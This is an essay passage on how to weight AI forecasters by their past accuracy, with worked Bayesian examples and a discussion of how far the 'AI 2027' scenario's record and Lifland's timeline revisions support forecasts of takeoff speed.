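Forecasters who have been right before seem to deserve more weight. One way to do this is to multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability they gave to what happened, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose two forecasters start with equal weights, and the first gave a 60% chance that an AI would reach some benchmark score by a certain date, while the second gave 20%. If the AI reaches it in time, their weights become 75% and 25%. If the first gives a one-year takeoff a 50% chance and the second gives it 10%, their weighted average rises from 30% to 40%.

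This calculation assumes that whatever made the first forecaster better on the benchmark also makes her better on takeoff. If there is only a 30% chance of that, and her record is otherwise irrelevant, her weight should be 57.5% and the average only 33%.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its panel is probably substantially underestimating AI progress. This is a good reason to give more weight to people who expected faster progress when estimating how soon AI will reach a given level, but a weaker reason to do so when estimating takeoff speed. An expert may have underestimated benchmark scores because companies bought more chips than she expected, and still be right about how quickly research gets harder. Also, if one trend drives the scores on ten benchmark questions, someone who expected a steeper trend will do better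 on most of them at once, so the questions are not ten independent tests of a forecaster.

The AI Futures Project has checked the predictions in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025, and estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo treats this as further support for his forecast, but the check overlaps with the anchors because it also uses revenue and coding speed-up. The estimate depends on which predictions the group includes. The scenario's largest error was about how prominent AI would be with the public, and a member of the group accepted that this prediction could have been left out because public awareness doesn't make AI improve faster. Without it, the estimated pace would be higher and the forecast earlier.

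A scenario that has been roughly right about 2025 and 2026 deserves credit, since many people thought it far too fast. But its move from AGI to superintelligence happens in 2027 and depends on assumptions about feedback that its earlier predictions barely tested. A sceptic about feedback who expected steady, rapid progress could have predicted those two years equally well. The likelihood ratio between the two views on that evidence would then be close to 1, however accurate the scenario has been.

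Lifland draws on his experience with his group's earlier model, which predicted December 2028 for a slightly stronger version of the automated coder. He chose 2030 because he suspected the model had flaws, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He therefore still sets his forecasts later than the new model's, though by less than before because the new model is better tested. His caution is reasonable, but neither date has been tested against an actual automated coder, and the newer forecast he is using to judge the old one may also be wrong.
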